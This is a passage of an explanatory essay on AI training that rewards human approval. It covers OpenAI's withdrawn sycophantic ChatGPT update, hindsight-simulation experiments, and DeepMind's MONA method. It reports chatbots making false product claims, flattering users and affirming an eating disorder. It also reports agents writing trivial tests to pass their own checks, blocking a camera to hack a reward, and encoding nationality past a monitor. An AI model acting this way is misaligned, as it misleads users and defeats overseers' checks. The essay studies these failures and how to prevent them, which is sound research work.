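OpenAI's withdrawn update involved real users of a product that about 500 million people used each week. The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes, along with others to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the use of fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases,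 but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model through sets of test questions, including tests of its behaviour, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, was not yet part of the release process.

The company also ran an A/B test, comparing a small number of users who were given the new model with other users. Those given the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons between replies and how much people use the model, so the test relied partly on the same kind of approval the company had just added to the reward. If users overrated flattering replies during training, they would probably overrate them in the test too, and a good result would not show whether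 the model was better or only more flattering.

Expert testers, employees who talked to each new model and judged whether it behaved as the company intended, came closer to noticing the problem. Some said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and favourable numbers, and launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

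The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The replies could be harmful as well as flattering. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user testing ChatGPT pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT supplied several, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". The test harmed nobody, but someone who really had the disorder might well have given such a reply a thumbs-up.

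In its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback. That addresses ratings given too early, but not users who stay mistaken or whose wishes change as they use the chatbot. The company also planned to let users choose between several personalities, which could make an agreeable chatbot easier to get.

The second account, three days later, focused on launch decisions. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to the impressions of people who had talked to the model, and might let volunteers try some models early. Willison (2025), a programmer, had called the first account "relatively thin" but welcomed the second as much more thorough,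 comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

Neither account includes the weight of the new reward, the size of users' preference in the A/B test or the result of training the same model without thumbs-up data. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not measure whether users made worse decisions, so we can't tell from this case whether they misread the replies, misjudged where the advice would lead or just liked the praise. We can tell that a leading company could train and test a model partly on users' approval, release it and then withdraw it within days.

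### How strong is the evidence?

The study by Wen and colleagues is still the best evidence of the three that training can make errors harder for people to spot, because it had real evaluators and an independent standard of correctness. Its programming half is now the stronger evidence, since the other half is in doubt. The simulation shows more fully how a model can learn to exploit its users, including a small minority of them, but only if people behave as the researchers assumed. The GPT-4o update required no such assumption because it involved real users, but there was no controlled comparison to show how much of the sycophancy came from their ratings.

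These weaknesses differ, so no single one explains why the cases agree. A bug that shortened passages can't explain why ChatGPT flattered people, and an unrealistic simulated user can't explain why students approved faulty programs. It is reasonable to conclude that training can exploit mistakes in approval, but how often this happens in current products and how much harm it causes are much less certain.

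In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", meaning that a simple score cannot capture everything people value. The corrected question-answering experiment counts against "inevitable", because its reward was still a single imperfect number, yet training on it raised accuracy by 23 points once the evaluator could see the passage. The researchers also usefully distinguish sycophancy, which exploits surface features that tend to please evaluators, from concealed errors, which exploit evaluators' blind spots.

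No one in the three cases trained a model on real people's approval and then measured how those people fared. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had nothing at stake beyond their pay, Williams and colleagues' users were simulated, and OpenAI published no follow-up of the people who had talked to the withdrawn model. The shopping experiment comes closer to measuring this, because it scores each piece of advice by whether the buyer ends up with the product he needed.

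## Asking for the rating after the outcome is shown

The shopper rated the chatbot five out of five before he had plugged in the television. A developer could ask him again later, but some results take months to arrive, and it would be wrong to give people bad advice just to learn how it turned out. Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), instead shows the evaluator a simulated result before asking for the rating.

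### From the answer to a simulated result

RLHS changes how developers collect ratings and leaves the rest of RLHF alone. In the shopping experiment it works like this:

1. The chatbot answers a customer's questions about three products.
2. The customer, played by a language model, decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A world model, which predicts what an action will lead to, generates the result of that decision without seeing what the chatbot wrote.
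4. The evaluator, who knows both the conversation and the result, rates the service or picks the better of two shops.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these judgements in the usual way.

The evaluator's hindsight can be partial or complete. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only how his own purchase turned out, as most real customers do. With oracle hindsight, he gets full information, including the facts about the products he turned down.

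Foresight value weighs the possible states of the world by the evaluator's beliefs, which the chatbot's answer y can shift. Hindsight simulation replaces those beliefs with the world model's probabilities, w(s):

expected hindsight value of y = Σ w(s) × EU(s, y)

The chatbot's answer still affects EU through what the customer does, but it can't change w. Suppose a listing omits a television's resolution, and the world model gives a 20 per cent chance of 8K. If the chatbot claims the set has 8K and the customer buys it at the best price, the expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. More insistent wording might raise the customer's confidence from 90 to 99 per cent, and his foresight value from 0.8 to 0.98, but the simulated value would stay at −0.6, so the chatbot gains nothing by insisting.

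Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate or is the chatbot's own, because the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate errors that don't depend on its output. They are right about exaggeration, but training with a fixed error can still teach the chatbot to give bad advice by steering people towards choices that the world model overrates. If the world model's estimate of the chance of 8K were 70 per cent when the true chance was 20, the purchase would look worth 0.4, and training would favour talking customers into it.

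The evaluator also still reads the conversation, so a pleasant tone can earn marks as before.

### How far ahead the evaluator has to see

A simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about an evaluator who sees N steps of the aftermath and compares two courses of events by the logistic choice rule. The rewards he doesn't see can change the difference between the two by at most:

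g^(N+1) × (reward range) / (1 − g)

Here g is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. The reward range is the gap between the best and worst reward possible in one step. If g is 0.9 and the reward range is 2, the possible error is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50.

Suppose one course of events leads by one point in the part the evaluator sees, and his sharpness is 1. After 10 simulated steps, someone who could see everything might prefer it anywhere from 0.5 to 99.9 per cent of the time, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. After 50 steps, the range is 71 to 75 per cent. The simulation has to run longer when the distant future matters more. With g at 0.99, the possible error is about 120 after 50 steps and takes more than 500 steps to fall below 1.

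These figures describe the worst case, in which everything after the cut-off goes as well as possible for one option and as badly as possible for the other. A buyer can usually see a television's resolution on the first evening, so showing one step of the outcome may be enough. But someone who leaves a job on an AI's advice may feel only relief in the first month and run short of money in the sixth.

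The theorem also assumes that the events shown are correct. If the simulator is wrong about the first step, showing more steps doesn't correct the mistake.

### Training chatbots in a simulated shop

In the shopping experiment, every product has eight features and a price, and the customer needs one particular feature. He can't see the features, so he has to ask the chatbot. The chatbot usually has the answer, but some listings don't specify the feature.

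Llama-3.1-70B played the customers. It reasoned about each purchase, chose a product or left without one, and then judged which of two shops had served it better. The researchers trained each chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons and tested it on 1,200 other scenarios.

They scored true utility on the scale from −1 to 1 described earlier and converted the five-point satisfaction ratings to the same scale, so a rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5, and 0.41 is about 3.8. The results below are for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, trained with each of three algorithms.

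| Algorithm | Rating, immediate feedback | Utility, immediate feedback | Rating, partial hindsight | Utility, partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.35 | +0.18 |
| SimPO | 0.94 | −0.49 | 0.37 | +0.16 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the customers bought something without the feature they needed. Buying nothing scores 0, so they would have done better to ignore the chatbot and not buy. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell sharply.

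Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the chatbot write new answers throughout training, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO) and SimPO, a similar method, use only the recorded comparisons. Customers fared significantly worse with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because a chatbot that keeps trying new answers has more chances to find ones that exploit the customer. With partial hindsight, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered.

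A utility of 0.18 is less poor than it may look, because in some scenarios no product on offer had the required feature, so even a perfect adviser couldn't average 1.

Oracle hindsight gave much the same results as partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the main problem is people's misprediction of consequences rather than their limited view of the facts. That seems too strong, because the customer was wrong about an already settled fact. Checking the listing before he rated would have corrected him without any simulation. The experiment is good evidence for letting evaluators check facts before they rate, but weaker evidence about consequences that depend on future events.

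Partial hindsight also missed some bad advice. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three models had them, priced at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight told him that the $950 model was the only suitable one, and he bought it. His utility was 770 / 950, or about 0.81, compared with 1 for the cheaper model. He would find that the racks adjust as promised and have no reason to give the chatbot a lower rating for the $180 he could have saved. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, since the customer never learns about the products he didn't buy.

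In the version of the paper published in 2026, Liang and colleagues added two tasks, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses. Hindsight simulation again served users substantially better than RLHF. They also tested the trained models on three public benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, HaluEval tests for invented facts, and TrustLLM tests trustworthiness more broadly. The models trained with hindsight consistently did better than the others, even after training on a single task. Whether a chatbot learns to be honest or to mislead people when advising shoppers, that behavior can therefore carry over to other subjects.

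All three kinds of advice suit the method well because the adviser has facts that the client lacks, and much of the advice can be checked against a menu, a syllabus or a product listing.

### The chatbots meet real people

So far, language models had judged the service. To see whether the results held for people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. In every scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO.

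Participants read a description of what they needed, asked about the feature or the price, and received replies the chatbot had generated in advance. They then bought a product or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether their product had the feature, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

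| | RLHF, immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company that compared them at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to choose the better one. The later ratings differ by more than a point. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the hindsight-trained chatbot. The researchers also measured the rate of invented claims in the replies, which was 80 per cent for the RLHF chatbot and zero for the hindsight-trained one.

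The differences are large, but they come from only ten scenarios. The significance tests treat participants as independent, although the ten people using the same chatbot in a scenario read replies from the same small prepared set. The very small p-values therefore overstate how certain the results are for other products. Participants also spent no money of their own and finished in about five minutes, so someone who "regretted" a purchase had lost very little.

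These people tested the chatbots but did not train them. To justify using a language model as the evaluator in training, Liang and colleagues compared its choices with people's in another ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but if the true rate of agreement on shops were 90 per cent, the model would still match the majority in all ten scenarios about a third of the time. The majority's choice also doesn't show how much the 30 participants disagreed with each other.

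### When the simulator has to read the answer

The protection in RLHS depends on separating what the AI writes from the facts that decide the result. The world model can leave out the chatbot's words because they don't affect the television, but in much AI work the AI's text is one of those facts. If an assistant drafts a message to an angry sister, for example, a simulator needs the draft to predict how she will take it. A draft that sounds kinder than it is could then skew the simulator's prediction as easily as a person's, and training could favour such drafts.

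For code, a developer can run the program instead of asking a model to simulate the result. Liang and colleagues describe a user who wants to fit a curve to some data. One program's curve passes through every point, and another's misses a few. An evaluator might prefer the first, although its curve fits the noise in this data set and would do badly on new data. Running both programs on new data would show this, even to an evaluator who knows little about statistics.

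Training can also make a language model a poor simulator. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) starts with a model that lists possible outcomes and gives each a probability. On layouts it hadn't seen, its estimates of a hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points. The researchers then trained it further on comparisons from a truthful judge, using the same choice rule as most reward models. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur in the situations described. A planner relying on the model then held back safe pushes.

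Training directly on outcomes kept the misplaced probability at or below 1.4 points. The paper presents its finding as proof that the distortion can happen, but doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary chatbots. Still, developers often already have a chatbot trained with RLHF, which would be the most convenient simulator, so they should check its predictions against real results before using it.

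An agent can sometimes learn more from a simulator than from the real environment. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) trained a small agent on office tasks, either in the real test software or in a language model's imitation of it. On tasks involving two applications, the agent trained in the imitation scored 64.7, compared with 60.8 for the one trained in the real software. With three applications, the scores were 34.5 and 28.6. The real software returned short, fixed error messages, while the imitation gave fuller explanations, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The agents could learn from these explanations, but their higher scores don't show that the simulator correctly predicted the results of real decisions.

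The choice of outcome matters as much as the accuracy of the prediction. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommendation system on the reactions of simulated users before any real user sees its suggestions. Training can't alter the simulator, which can predict how the same user would react to several different items, something nobody can observe in real life. A model with 1.7 billion parameters matched or beat much larger ones on recommendation tasks. But the simulator predicts engagement, and in the four-week trial of warm chatbots, some people came to want the AI more while liking it less. Judged by engagement, that would have been a success even if the forecast were perfect.

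A simulation may also stop too early. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation and scoring all of it against the user's goal, so a clarifying question can get credit for the better answer it leads to. This corrects a weakness of rating one reply at a time, but the simulation ends before the user has acted on anything.

Even a long simulation can leave out the effects on other people. The shopper's rating covers only what happened to the shopper. If an assistant helps someone write a cutting message to his sister, he may still be pleased with it a month later, and his rating will reflect her distress only to the extent that he notices it and cares. Developers would have to decide which people's outcomes to simulate, and how to weigh them, before asking for a rating.

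### Judging advice by luck

Good advice can turn out badly, and people tend to judge decisions by their results, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to judge decisions whose results they already knew. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and extend his life, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. People rated the decision more highly when told that the patient had survived than when told that he had died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. Participants who were asked about it said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

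Outcome bias is less harmful in training than it sounds. If evaluators score each piece of advice by its actual result, good and bad luck cancel out over many similar cases, and the average score approaches the advice's expected utility. But most approval-based training uses comparisons, which record only that one option did better than another and lose much of the information about how much better it did.

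Suppose an assistant advises travellers on whether to buy insurance. A traveller who skips it is 1 point better off on 95 trips in 100 and 50 points worse off on the other five, so skipping is worth −1.55 points on average, compared with 0 for buying. An evaluator who knows these odds and compares the options beforehand, with a sharpness of 2, prefers skipping only 4 per cent of the time. If he compares them after seeing how one trip went, he prefers skipping about 84 per cent of the time, because most trips go well. Collecting more comparisons would only increase the reward model's confidence that skipping is better, which is wrong.

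So hindsight can be worse than an informed forecast when disasters are rare. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about comparing two particular courses of events, not about the average over everything that might have happened. A follow-up survey covers only the trip that took place, but a simulator can avoid the problem by running the same trip a hundred times and showing the evaluator all the results.

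Knowing the result also distorts people's memory of what they could have known, an effect called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some of them that one of four possible outcomes had occurred, then asked how likely each outcome had been, given the description. People gave a higher probability to the outcome they had been told about, whether or not it was the true one, and were largely unaware that the information had influenced them.

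An evaluator with hindsight bias may blame an AI for failing to predict something that nobody could have predicted. Suppose an assistant correctly says that a repair has a 90 per cent chance of working, but the repair fails. The evaluator feels that the failure was obvious all along and gives the estimate a low mark. If many evaluators do this, the assistant could learn to add a warning about every remote risk. When an evaluator compares two answers that led to the same result, the bias may affect both about equally and do less harm.

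Liang and colleagues discuss neither bias, and both had little opportunity to affect their shopping experiment, because whether a product had a feature was a matter of fact and a chatbot that could read the listing should have got it right. The results of medical, financial and career advice depend much more on chance. Developers could reduce the effect of both biases by asking evaluators only how well things turned out and calculating the quality of the advice later.

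### Training on real delayed results

Waiting for real results avoids the simulator's mistakes, but developers who wait have to deal with missing results, slow learning and people who never reply. In an earlier version of their paper, Liang and colleagues presented the benefit of hindsight as something a developer could get simply by delaying human feedback.

Online advertisers have worked on this problem for years. A customer may click on an advertisement today and buy next week, so a system that counts every click not yet followed by a purchase as a failure will undervalue advertisements for things people think about before buying. *DMRL* (2026) reviews several corrections, such as modelling how much time has passed since the click. Other methods predict the long-term result from early signals, and *DMRL* predicts long-term rewards from what happens soon after a change.

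Using such a prediction makes the reward depend on a forecast again. The developer can fit this forecast to past cases with known long-term results, which is an advantage over the shopper's forecast. But it may stop working once an AI learns to produce the early signals by other means. For example, if customers who return to a chatbot within a week have usually been satisfied a year later, a developer might reward early returns. A chatbot could then earn that reward by leaving its advice unfinished so that customers come back.

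Success may also be too rare to learn from. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on business tasks that can be replayed from a saved starting point. Decisions made in identical circumstances can therefore be compared, which the players in the beer game could never do. But according to the paper, when few attempts succeed, a small group may contain no successes, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives the training algorithm nothing to compare. If 2 per cent of attempts succeed, for example, about 85 per cent of groups of eight will contain only failures.

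An agent can use real results without any change to its training. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on replayed weeks of real events. After each simulated day, one version of the agent receives a note listing its commitments, how they were resolved, and statistics such as its number of false alarms. Another method starts three agents at once and drops the weaker ones on the second and seventh days. Dropping agents early saves money, but it may remove one that made sound decisions and got poor results on the first day.

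Rewarding an AI for real results gives it a reason to influence them, and an AI that acts over several steps could do so in ways that bring back multi-step reward hacking. The shopping chatbot could not do this because its part ended when the customer chose. None of these projects trained an AI adviser on ratings from people who had lived with the results of its advice for weeks, so the evidence that hindsight improves advice still comes from simulated results.

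## Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

A developer can remove an AI's reason to influence later results by rewarding each action for what an evaluator expects it to achieve, and ignoring what happens afterwards. Researchers call this evaluator the overseer. The overseer's forecast is meant to protect people, even though the forecast was the weak point in the shopper's rating.

### Acting on considered approval

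Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, a man called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the one with the highest expected rating. *Abstract approval-direction* states the rule as maximising V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider action *a* to be good upon reflection.

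A goal-directed agent instead takes whatever action it expects to achieve its goal. Suppose Hugh runs a shop and wants fewer complaints. An agent with the goal of reducing complaints could take down the complaints form. Arthur would leave the form alone, because Hugh would rate its removal badly. But Arthur would also pass up a helpful change to the delivery schedule if Hugh couldn't see why it would please customers.

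Arthur aims for a considered rating, and a shopper who thought carefully about the 8K claim would look up the listing before giving five out of five. Developers can't collect many ratings of this quality, so in practice they would have to train on quicker ones. More thought also doesn't help when the agent knows something the overseer can't find out. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* describes a related problem. An overseer may rate many strategies as good when some of them are bad, and the ratings then don't stop the agent from choosing a bad one.

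### Two training objectives

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method with a similar aim, developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training credits an action only with its immediate reward. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead when giving it.

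At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises:

r(t) + g × r(t+1) + g² × r(t+2) + …

MONA trains it to maximise:

I(t) + A(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t and g is the discount factor. I(t) is the immediate reward for what the action has achieved, and A(t) is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward is often zero in the middle of a task, when there is no outcome to assess yet.

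Suppose an agent has to speed up a website. It first writes a tool to measure loading times and then changes the site. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent is rewarded for writing a tool that underreports loading times, because the site later seems fast. In MONA, the agent's reward for writing the tool depends only on the overseer's judgment of it at that step, so the agent has no reason to rig the tool to improve later measurements.

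The agent can still carry out long plans. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict. This works only if the approval does not depend on the action's observed consequences.

The paper's main theorem uses a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that variable, to a reward in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state of the world and every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces and the two rewards for that action.

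The theorem describes what training rewards, which may differ from what a trained model does. A model could have learned to pursue distant goals before MONA training began. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence A(t), for instance by convincing the overseer that an action will turn out well.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA produces the best possible agent if approval equals the value of the agent's new position under perfect play from then on. If approval instead equals the value of that position with a particular expert in charge, they prove that the agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, a chess program that always picks the move after which a grandmaster would have the best chances will play at least as well as he does, and better if he sometimes misses such moves. Both proofs assume exact approval, so they don't cover an overseer whose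 forecasts are wrong.

### Easy tests, then poor code

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the program. A fixed copy of the model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The model being trained then wrote the program, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed.

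Suppose a varied set of tests and a trivial set both get full marks, which the experiment weighted at 0.1. If the program passes 70 per cent of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones, the test-writing step earns this much credit:

| | Varied tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 |
| MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests, while MONA favours neither set.

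After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and the program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept back. The researchers trained ten agents with each method. Both methods used the same grades, so MONA's advantage did not come from better oversight.

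MONA gave the agent no reason to write thorough tests either. The agent probably wrote them because the model already tended to, and the grades may even have pushed it slightly towards simple tests, which are easier to get right. The researchers had also told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

### Blocking the camera

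The second experiment used a much simpler agent, which moves around a grid of 16 squares and pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in only one of the two boxes, and a camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

If the direct route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 30, the agent earns 0.90 for the first and 1.70 for the second, so ordinary reinforcement learning finds the second. For MONA, the researchers used as approval the reward that an agent behaving as intended could expect to earn from each position. Moving a box towards the camera delays the intended result, so it earns less approval than heading for the hole.

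Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the DeepMind team's released data for a version with a small neural network. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never hacked it and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath checked the published difference between the agents but did not retrain these agents.

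Farquhar and colleagues then varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon as long as the task is ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When the hack required more boxes, it took more steps and appeared only at longer horizons. A developer would rarely know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess and keep the horizon short.

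A short horizon also doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent can stumble on the start of a hack that earns reward early. A longer horizon doesn't always improve results either. In a small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91, and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the path that seems better over two steps turns out worse.

The researchers also added random errors to the approval. The penalty for a wasted step is only 0.01, so even modest errors can make a wrong move look best. As the errors grew, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents performed well without hacking at some horizons. With no approval, agents again needed a longer horizon, but they hacked less than agents trained with very inaccurate approval.

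These results provide little evidence about persuasion, because the errors were random and the agent had no way to make the overseer overrate a particular move.

Another test started with a network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to train a new network. MONA must therefore change which behavior is rewarded, since keeping an agent from discovering the hack would not have helped with a network that already used it.

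Ordinary training doesn't always lead to the hack. The team also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

### Loans and simulated results

The third main experiment used artificial loan applications. The agent summarised each application and accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers biased the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70 per cent of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

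Ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that scored above this limit while rarely triggering the monitor. Changing only the nationality on each application made these agents' scores fall sharply, so the agents were using information they weren't supposed to pass on. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The monitor may have had little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

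Next, they changed how they calculated approval. A model that stayed fixed during training read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still optimised only one step, but nationality affected the decisions again. The agent had learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to the rewarded answer.

Farquhar and colleagues call this a return of multi-step reward hacking. The label is debatable, because in an appendix they use "single-step hack" for a similar strategy that exploits the decision-maker's existing habits. Either way, the reward for an earlier action depended on the result of a later decision, which MONA is meant to prevent.

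### Forecasts that an AI can inflate, outcomes that it can engineer

Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a warning about hindsight feedback. They cite Liang and colleagues, who worry about an AI that makes people expect too much, but they worry more about an AI that arranges for the results to look good. They argue that for future systems with abilities far beyond people's, it will be safer to rely on foresight and tackle misleading single actions by other means.

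| What the AI does | Approval based on foresight | Feedback based on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about facts it can't change | Can reward the claim | Exposes the claim |
| Prepares an early step so that later results look good | Gives no credit for the later results | Can reward the preparation |

MONA would not have helped the shopper. If his whole chat counts as one action, the chatbot's false claim about 8K still earns five out of five. Feedback given in hindsight works here because the chatbot can't change whether the television has 8K.

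In the loan experiment, the simulated decision depended directly on the agent's text, and the reward was biased. In the shopping experiment, the world model didn't take the chatbot's text as input, and the score measured whether buyers got what they needed. If the loan reward had been fair, a summary that steered the fixed model towards well-rewarded decisions might have been a good summary. So the loan experiment shows that hindsight can fail when an AI can influence a badly measured outcome, but not that it fails for shopping advice.

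An overseer can probably combine the methods by using some outcomes in his ratings and leaving out others. Suppose an agent books flights for a customer. Before rating a booking, the overseer could check the airline's records to see whether the ticket exists. He could leave out the customer's later satisfaction score if the agent writes the messages that influence it. The agent would then gain nothing from a false claim about the ticket, or from prompting the customer to give a high score. This only works if the developer can tell which outcomes the agent can influence, which gets harder as agents gain access to more systems.

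Another option is to let overseers study how past actions turned out before they judge new ones. Learning from other people's cases may improve their forecasts without rewarding the agent for its own results. But if they keep learning from the agent they are training, its results still affect its reward, only later. They might start to approve of a kind of action because good scores usually follow it, without knowing that the agent gets those scores by other means. Neither paper tests a combination.

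The disagreement is mostly about future systems. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect.

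### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to build approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The later ones base approval more on results and let the agent use more strategies, including ones that nobody understands.

1. The overseer predicts how he would finish the task himself after the agent's action, and approves if the action would help him. The agent can't learn plans that he would be unable to complete.
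2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. The agent can now learn plans that he could recognise as good but not carry out, though not plans whose merits he can't see. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. This allows cleverer plans, but the overseer may no longer know why an action scores well. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary gave away the applicant's nationality, correctly bet on a high reward and never mention the reason.
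4. The overseer finishes the task himself, in a simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the reward he gets. This doesn't prevent hacks that he might complete without noticing, and the agent gains by nudging him towards them. The fixed model in the loan experiment played this part.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If it isn't, the agent at least can't learn hacks that depend on things the simulator leaves out.
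6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer works out approval from the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning and gives up all of MONA's protection.

Hindsight simulation is closest to having the overseer finish the task in a simulator, because the customer acts on the advice and then sees a simulated result. Training rewards the chatbot for nudging him towards products he will later rate highly, which is what a good shop assistant does, as long as the later rating is sound.

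The list assumes that an overseer can judge every action, but training may need millions of judgements, so developers would probably use a model to predict them. Heath tried this in the camera task. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of the hack, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

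This doesn't show that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The classifiers also needed examples that someone had already labelled as hacks, but MONA is meant for cases where people can't recognise hacks.

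### Where wrong forecasts still do damage

In an update three months after the paper, the MONA researchers noted that chatbot training often already resembles MONA, since it doesn't credit a reply for what happens later in the conversation. They think this avoids multi-step reward hacking and is safer than training on the final results of long tasks. MONA also allows optimising a measured reward over a few steps. But ordinary chatbot training can still produce sycophancy and false claims, so if it is close to MONA, these problems can occur under MONA too.

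The test-writing task also contained a hack that needs only one step. The agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer instead of solving the problem. MONA doesn't prevent this, so the overseer has to notice it in the code.

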